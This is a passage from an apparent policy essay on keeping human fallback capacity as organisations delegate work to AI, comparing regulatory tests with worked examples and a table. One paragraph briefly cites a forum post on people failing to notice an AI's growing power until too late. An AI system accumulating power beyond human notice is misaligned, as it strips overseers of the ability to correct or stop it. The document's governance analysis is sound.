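Staff can keep all their skill and still fall short because more people depend on them. Suppose a hospital's staff could treat 100 patients a day before it adopted AI. With AI it treats 200, and the hospital across town closes. If the AI then stops, the staff can still treat 100 patients a day, but the other 100 have nowhere to go.

This can happen gradually. Suppose that people working by hand can supply 1.5 times the minimum a city needs, and that the need grows by 5% a year while the number of workers and their skill stay the same. After n years, they can still meet it only if

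1.05ⁿ ≤ 1.5.

The city passes the test for eight years and fails in the ninth. More practice wouldn't help much, because nobody has forgotten anything. The city would have to train more people, build up stocks or stop adding patients who could be treated only with AI. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* makes a related point about individuals, that a drop in performance when people lose a useful tool doesn't show that using it damaged their skills.

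The minimum service level should therefore reflect what people need now, and the regulator should raise it as dependence grows. Otherwise, organisations could keep passing a test designed for a smaller population. But this revives the objection that the line is too strict. Modern countries couldn't feed themselves with hand tools, even if every citizen knew how to use a scythe, yet few people conclude that tractors are unsafe. Farmers own millions of tractors from many manufacturers, so the tractors are unlikely to all stop at once, whereas one company can withdraw an AI model from every customer on the same day. Producing more than people could manage unaided is therefore most worrying when it depends on a few shared systems.

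### Finding out too late

An organisation that fails the test may have crossed the line years ago. If a hospital were ordered to stop using AI at that point, nobody there could take over, so the order would cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. The hospital would have to keep using the AI while it rebuilt its staff's competence, and it would have no fallback if it were forced to stop before then.

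Regulators can reduce this problem by acting before a crew fails. Suppose a plant allows 30 minutes for takeover. Its crew takes 15 minutes in this year's drills, and the time is growing by three minutes a year, so the crew will reach the limit in five years. If retraining takes two years, the plant has to start it within three years, when the crew takes 24 minutes and still passes every drill.

Gan and Gan calculate a similar margin for an organisation that needs staff to detect errors when an automated checker fails. Let K be the capability the staff need, q the share of it that survives each period, and L the number of periods before new training takes effect. If no other help arrives, they must start with at least

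K / q^(L − 1).

If staff lose 10% of their capability each period and training takes four periods to help, they need about 37% more capability than the minimum when the checker fails (1/0.9³ ≈ 1.372). They need less if checking by hand during the failure keeps them in practice, or if trainees are already due to qualify.

The trend may not be steady, however. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a forum post about switching AI off, discusses the danger that people won't notice an AI's growing power until it is too late, and says rapid gains make this worse. A company that delegates most of a function between two annual drills gets no useful trend from them. It should test its staff before each large increase in delegation, and decide beforehand what result would make it stop. Mohseni draws on a related idea from the theory of conflict. A party gaining power can't credibly promise to keep today's terms,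 so the weaker party may do better to act while it still can.

### Time limits and graded requirements

One alternative to the pass-or-fail line is to limit how long people would need to recover a function. Delegation would be acceptable if they could rebuild their competence within the time that stocks, a machine backup or a safe suspension of the service could cover for them. A plant whose staff can't run the unit today would pass if retraining them took four months and the plant had six months' supply of its product in storage.

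Gan and Gan support this kind of flexibility. They accept that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it can delay a decision, suspend a service or use another reliable check. An organisation can also work more cautiously for a while. In their simulation, when the checker fails, the organisation with the strongest checker detects 21.5% of errors if it accepts false alarms on 5% of good work, and 50.6% if it accepts them on 20%.

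The weakness of a time limit is that nobody knows B until they try. The American effort to relearn how to make Fogbank fell behind schedule despite years of warning. An estimate of four months becomes worthless if the only instructor retires. Six months of stock will run out sooner if every other plant has stopped too.

Another option is to set requirements according to people's roles and the possible harm, which is closer to the "governable dependence" that *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* proposes. Under that approach, people can delegate some functions completely with little consequence, but they have to keep the relevant abilities if they are expected to question the AI's work, supervise it, recover from its failure or take responsibility for it. The aim isn't to make people as independent of AI as possible. A regulator would have to decide which abilities each role requires.

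The table applies the three versions of the line to invented cases.

| Function | Pass-or-fail line | Limit on rebuilding time | Requirements graded by role and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing logos, which nobody at the agency can still do by hand | Fails | Passes, since clients can wait | No human reserve |
| Checking prescriptions, which pharmacists can take over within the hour | Passes | Passes | Drills and planted errors |
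| Making a hospital chemical, with four months' retraining and six months' stock | Fails | Passes | Protected stock and a qualified instructor |
| Flying an airliner too unstable for any pilot | Fails | Fails without a machine backup | Independent machine backup, or no approval |

Grading gives the most sensible answer in each row, but it also gives companies the most to argue about, because every firm has a reason to claim that its function belongs in a lower grade. A regulator could also approve a hundred low-risk cases one at a time and overlook that they all depend on the same model.

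The pass-or-fail line is harder to weaken by argument. Like any fixed minimum, it also applies whenever a withdrawal happens, so the regulator doesn't have to estimate how likely one is, an advantage Gan and Gan point out. In their simulation, a requirement to detect at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails adds nothing to costs for organisations with the two weaker checkers, and about 15% for the one with the strongest.

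A regulator could draw the line at the loss of human fallback by default and allow exceptions. To get an exception, an organisation that failed the fallback test would have to show that a safe shutdown, a stockpile or an independent machine could cover the time it needed to rebuild human competence, and that other organisations weren't counting on the same reserve. If it couldn't show this, it would keep the AI running while it trained people, but could not delegate any more of the function until they passed the test.
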